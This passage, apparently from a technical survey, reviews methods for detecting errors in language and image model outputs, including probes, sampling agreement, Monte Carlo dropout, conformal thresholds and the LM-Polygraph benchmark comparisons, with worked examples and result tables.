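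The set-level scores may also partly reflect subject matter. Jazbec and colleagues found that some of the 1,000 classes, such as particular animals or objects, produce more uncertain images than others, so the filter changes the mix of classes. Classes that the model draws badly are a confounder here, as difficult questions are for a probe, and comparing images within a class would control for them. In the researchers' examples of black swans and Tibetan terriers, the most uncertain images look worse, but their main figures pool all the classes.

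*EMoE* (2025) measures disagreement between the expert subnetworks of a text-to-image model. This disagreement varied with how well images matched their prompts, and it was much higher for a Finnish translation of a prompt than for the English original.

### Which findings carry over from language models

Monte Carlo dropout has detected errors well in at least one kind of image model. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) compared how well six uncertainty methods flagged anatomical errors. Dropout was among the best for single pixels, regions and whole images, including on data from other medical centres. The base model was trained with dropout, as the translation systems of 2020 were, so the result is little evidence about image models trained without it.

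Poor transfer between datasets is another recurring problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained DeMTS on one question set and tested it on another, its average AUROC fell from its usual 0.87 to 0.735. TRE, which needs no training, had averages above 0.735.

Consistent errors are a risk in images too. Doctors may use a diffusion model to reconstruct a scan from incomplete measurements. A common check is to make several reconstructions and see where they differ, but *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) warns that this check can present a hallucination as a confident feature. If every reconstruction contained the same invented lesion, the variance there would be close to zero.

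So far, probes on image models have been used more to predict image quality than to detect errors. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) predicts the quality of the final image from the model's attention maps, and *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) describes similar probes that let a system stop generating a poor image early. An image can score well on quality and still contain errors, such as a hand with six fingers in a sharp, attractive picture.

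Several comparisons are missing for diffusion language models. The code study averaged the states of all response tokens, so it did not test whether reading the exact answer token would help, as Orgad and colleagues had found. The studies of factual questions did not compare entropy with a standard linear probe. None of these studies used Monte Carlo dropout to flag wrong text. The closest work is *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which averages predictions over different possible weights but uses the resulting uncertainty to decide which tokens to fill in first.

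## Thresholds, cost and combined signals

All of these detectors produce a score, so a developer has to choose a threshold above which the system flags an output, and decide what happens to flagged outputs. The system might add a warning, decline to answer, or send the output to a person. How useful the flags are depends on both the detector and how often the model is wrong.

### The same detector with rare and common errors

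Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong outputs and also flags 20% of correct ones. The table shows its results for 1,000 outputs, first when 50 are wrong and then when 500 are wrong.

| | 50 wrong | 500 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 40 | 400 |
| Right outputs flagged | 190 | 100 |
| All flags | 230 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 17% | 80% |
| Errors among the unflagged outputs | 10 of 770 (1.3%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

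The detector is equally good in both columns, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when only 50 outputs are wrong, right outputs outnumber them by 19 to 1, and 20% of 950 is far more than 80% of 50. In general,

share of flags that are real errors = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of errors caught, and f is the share of right outputs flagged.

Flags can be worth checking even if most are false alarms. If missing an error costs 20 times as much as checking an output, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1 in 20, or 5%. In the first column, the error rate is above 5% for flagged outputs and below it for unflagged ones, so the detector saves 770 checks. In the second column, even the unflagged outputs are wrong 20% of the time, so every output is worth checking at these costs.

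*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a real example, from a detector used to build datasets rather than to check language models. On two sets where 100% and 82% of the examples were genuine, the share of flags that were correct averaged 0.955. On a third set, where 10.5% were genuine, it was 0.183. The formula predicts 0.177 from the third set's own rates.

In *HalluScan* (2026), the hallucination rate was 93% on scientific questions and 2.5% on commonsense ones. Thresholds tuned on subjects with many hallucinations reached an F1 score of 0.06 on the commonsense questions, barely above the 0.05 that flagging every answer would have scored.

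### Setting a threshold on labelled answers

Few raw scores are realistic probabilities, so developers usually set the threshold using labelled answers. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) choose a target error rate, then take the most lenient threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers in a labelled set at or below that target.

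A threshold can meet the target by luck, however. Suppose it accepts 200 labelled answers, of which 10 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be higher. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, therefore require an upper bound on the error rate to meet the target. One such bound, named after Hoeffding, is

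observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. With δ = 0.05, the example gives 0.05 + 0.087 = 0.137. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives 0.083. The threshold would therefore pass a 10% target with the second bound but not with the first. Strict targets need a lot of data. Even if none of the accepted answers is wrong, certifying a 5% error rate takes 59 of them with Clopper–Pearson and 600 with Hoeffding.

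Dong and Shinnou tested this on TriviaQA with semantic entropy as the score. They split the data at random 100 times, using half to set the threshold and half to test it. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 11.5% of the questions when it answered them all. With a target error rate of 5% and the Clopper–Pearson bound, it answered 71.6% of the questions and was wrong on 4.2% of those. Qwen2.5-3B was wrong on 16.3% when it answered them all. No threshold met its 5% target in 34 of the 100 splits, and in the others it answered only 23.8% of the questions on average. Abstaining also withholds some correct answers, as with Patel and colleagues' rule.

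The guarantee applies to errors as the labels define them. Here, an answer counted as right if it was similar enough to the reference, a standard that may be lenient. Orgad and colleagues found that a closely related model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, got 31% of trivia questions wrong, although differences in prompts and questions could explain part of the gap.

The proof also does not quite cover the experiments. It assumes a fixed list of thresholds and divides δ among them, because trying many thresholds makes it likelier that one passes by luck. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou instead tried every score in the labelled set as a threshold, without dividing δ. They justify this by citing a procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order, but that procedure has to stop at the first failure, and their printed algorithm continues. On a set of commonsense questions, Vicuna-13B passed a 5% target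 in only 14 of 100 splits, and its average error rate in those was 5.5%.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking. In the standard version, which *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) sets out, one scores n labelled examples and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a permitted failure rate α, the threshold is the score in position

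(1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If a new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the others, so it has a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the scoring method is poor, but the system then has to discard more to meet it.

Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to long answers in 2024. Their method splits an answer into claims, gives each one a risk score and deletes those that score above a threshold. To set the threshold, it finds, for each labelled answer, the cut-off that would remove every false claim, and then ranks these cut-offs. A 90% guarantee means that at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claims. An empty answer also meets this condition. According to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior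 Sampling* (2026), such filtering often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that some methods limit the probability that a system both answers and is wrong. A system that answers only 10% of questions would meet a 5% limit of this kind even if half its answers were wrong. Dong and Shinnou's method limits the error rate among the answers given, which is the guarantee someone reading those answers needs.

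Conformal guarantees also hold only on average over all questions. A 90% success rate could be 99% on the easiest 80% of questions and 54% on the rest.

### When the questions or the model change

All of these guarantees assume that new questions and answers come from the same source as the labelled ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) filtered claims written by Qwen3-4B using a threshold set with claims from another source. It concluded that the filter was not robust to this change.

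A new model can require a new detector as well as a new threshold. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors on small, compressed models that run on a user's device, and found that the detectors' ranking changed between model families. It recommends retesting the detector on the model that will be used. It also recommends comparing the model's measured accuracy with published figures, since an implausible value may mean the automatic labels are wrong.

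A developer can estimate the current error rate and the share of errors that the detector misses by regularly labelling a random sample of all recent outputs. Labelling only the flagged outputs is not enough, because the missed errors are among the unflagged ones.

### Why two signals can meet a stricter target

Some target error rates cannot be reached because many wrong answers get the lowest possible uncertainty score. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have a semantic entropy of zero and 80 of those are wrong. Any threshold that accepts some answers must accept all 400 of these, so even the strictest one has an error rate of 20%.

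Phillips and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B gave many trivia answers, both right and wrong, with zero entropy. A probe on the hidden state before the answer gave those same answers a range of scores, so the researchers trained a logistic regression on both entropy and the probe score.

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 versus 0.813) but a lower one for Qwen3 4B (0.844 versus 0.888). The two scores were only moderately correlated, so combining them could improve on both.

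Combining the probe with entropy-based scores usually helped. With entropy-based scores alone, Ministral 8B could not get its error rate on biomedical questions below 15% while still answering a useful share of them. Adding the probe lowered that limit. On the hardest question set, which covered medicine, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably bring the error rate closer to the target. Stacking detectors also failed to help in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's re-test.

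### Distance from the activations of good answers

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) presents another way to combine activations with token confidence. The method measures how far each token's hidden state lies from the hidden states in good answers. A model's original training text is usually not public, so the researchers have the model answer labelled questions and use the tokens from the answers that score well as the reference.

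At each layer, they calculate the average μ of these hidden states and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers in the states vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new hidden state h, in the squared form they use, is

distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ adjusts the distance for how much hidden states usually vary in each direction. For example, suppose each hidden state had two uncorrelated numbers, with averages of 0 and variances of 4 and 1. The state (2, 0) would have a distance of 2²/4 = 1, while (0, 2) would have a distance of 2²/1 = 4. Both are 2 units from the average, but a value of 2 is more unusual for the second number.

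The score for a whole answer takes four further steps:

1. Average the distances over the answer's tokens, which gives one number per layer.
2. Use principal component analysis to reduce these numbers to ten, because neighbouring layers give similar values.
3. Add the probability of the whole answer as another input.
4. Train a linear regression on labelled answers to predict quality from these inputs.

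The version reported here uses relative distances. The researchers take each token's distance from good answers and subtract its distance from general background text, so a token counts as suspect when it is further from the good answers than from the background text.

Earlier methods averaged the hidden states and then measured a single distance, and they usually ranked answers little better than chance. Measuring a distance for each token worked much better. Taking the reference tokens only from good answers also helped, by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets, on the scale described next.

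### Rejection curves and the results on new data

Vazhentsev and colleagues use the same kind of measure as Goloburda and colleagues, the prediction rejection ratio. It uses the area under the rejection curve, which shows the average quality of the remaining answers as one discards the most suspect:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the best order − area for random).

Suppose a score ranks four answers, from most to least suspect, as wrong, right, wrong, right. The share of right answers is 0.50 at first, then 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00 as the first three are discarded in turn. These four shares average 0.67. The best order gives 0.50, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.00, which average 0.79, and random orders average 0.50. The PRR is therefore (0.67 − 0.50) / (0.79 − 0.50), or about 0.57. Unlike AUROC, the PRR also works when quality lies on a scale, as it does for translations.

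The table gives PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B. In cells with an arrow, the first number is the result after training on the same dataset, and the second is the result after training only on other datasets. The hybrid uses the answer's probability alone when the distance-based score is low, and otherwise mixes the two rankings.

| Test set | Answer probability, no training | SAPLMA | Regression with distance and probability | Hybrid |
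|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 0.218 | 0.313 → 0.075 | 0.408 → 0.314 | 0.297 → 0.229 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.490 → 0.129 | 0.575 → 0.304 | 0.506 → 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.112 → 0.009 | 0.353 → 0.122 | 0.308 → 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.388 → 0.091 | 0.542 → 0.598 | 0.653 → 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.481 → −0.097 | 0.816 → 0.681 | 0.609 → 0.770 |

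When trained and tested on the same dataset, the regression beat the answer's probability on four of these five sets. It also had the best average rank in the main comparison, which covered eleven datasets. On new data it lost much of its advantage, and on two sets it did worse than the answer's probability. SAPLMA, a probe on a single layer, fell to about the level of random ordering.

The hybrid was the safest choice on new data, partly because it relies heavily on the answer's probability. On three of the five sets, its score was within about 0.01 of the baseline that uses only this probability. Its large gain over that baseline was on MMLU, where it unexpectedly did better without MMLU training data than with it. The result may therefore depend on training details as well as how familiar the data are.

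The regression added 7.6% to the running time, while semantic entropy with five sampled answers added 350%. The regression needs labelled answers, but 200 to 500 of them gave most of the benefit on most datasets.

### No overall winner in LM-Polygraph

These tests used LM-Polygraph, a software framework that runs many detectors under the same conditions. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 30 methods using the framework. The tasks were four kinds of question answering, news summaries, translation from French and German, and checking facts in biographies in four languages.

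The methods belong to four families: those that use token probabilities, those that compare several sampled answers, those that measure distance from training examples, and those that ask the model about its own answer. The table gives PRRs for Mistral 7B. The last two columns cover the same translations, scored with COMET for translation quality and with AlignScore for factual agreement with a reference.

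| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Summaries | German–English, COMET | German–English, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.36 | −0.33 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
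| SAR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| DegMat | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Mahalanobis distance, averaged states | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| P(True) | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

DegMat samples several answers and uses a second model to measure how closely they agree in meaning. The full version of SAR also compares sampled answers.

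No method was best on every task. Token probabilities did best on multiple-choice questions, where sampled answers have little room to differ. Methods that compare samples did best on free-form questions and summaries. For translation, the best method depended on how quality was measured. Output length also made a large difference. The answer's probability had a PRR of 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 for those of more than 210 characters, while DegMat scored 0.64 and 0.63. SAR was the most consistent across lengths.

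On the biographies, claim-conditioned probability did best or tied for best in every language. On text from Mistral 7B, the method's AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for plain probability. Yeh and colleagues had found no such benefit, but they used other models to compute the probabilities of ChatGPT's text. Vashurin and colleagues criticise that practice and let each model write its own biographies.

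The benchmark did not include trained probes or Monte Carlo dropout, so it cannot rank the three signals. Its main tests used only two models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters. Asking a model about its answer may work better with stronger models. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence reached a PRR of 0.44, while the best method that compared its samples reached 0.32.

### What each signal requires

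The table compares what the main signals require. All of them also need labelled answers to set a threshold with a known error rate.

| Signal | Labels needed to build it | Access | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | None | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement between sampled answers | None | Text, plus token probabilities for some versions | Several more answers |
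| Stated confidence | None | Text | Little, or one more reply |
| Linear probe | Usually hundreds or more | Activations | Almost none |
| Distance and probability regression | Hundreds or more | Activations and token probabilities | About 8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | Control of the network, ideally one trained with dropout | Often 10 to 30 passes |

A trained detector can work without activations. LARS is a small Transformer that learns from the question, the answer and the token probabilities. In Kang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.861 on TriviaQA and 0.834 on school mathematics, compared with 0.850 and 0.815 for SAPLMA. LARS also reached 0.852 on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini, where SAPLMA could not run.

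Training helped much less on long biographies. With Llama, LARS scored 0.677, while the model's own stated confidence, which needs only text, scored 0.698. Stated confidence also scored highest on GPT-4o-mini's biographies, at 0.717.

An interface may return token probabilities for one model but not for another from the same company, so a developer has to check the documentation for the exact model. If the interface returns only text, the remaining options are to compare sampled answers, ask the model for its confidence, or run the text through a separate open model.
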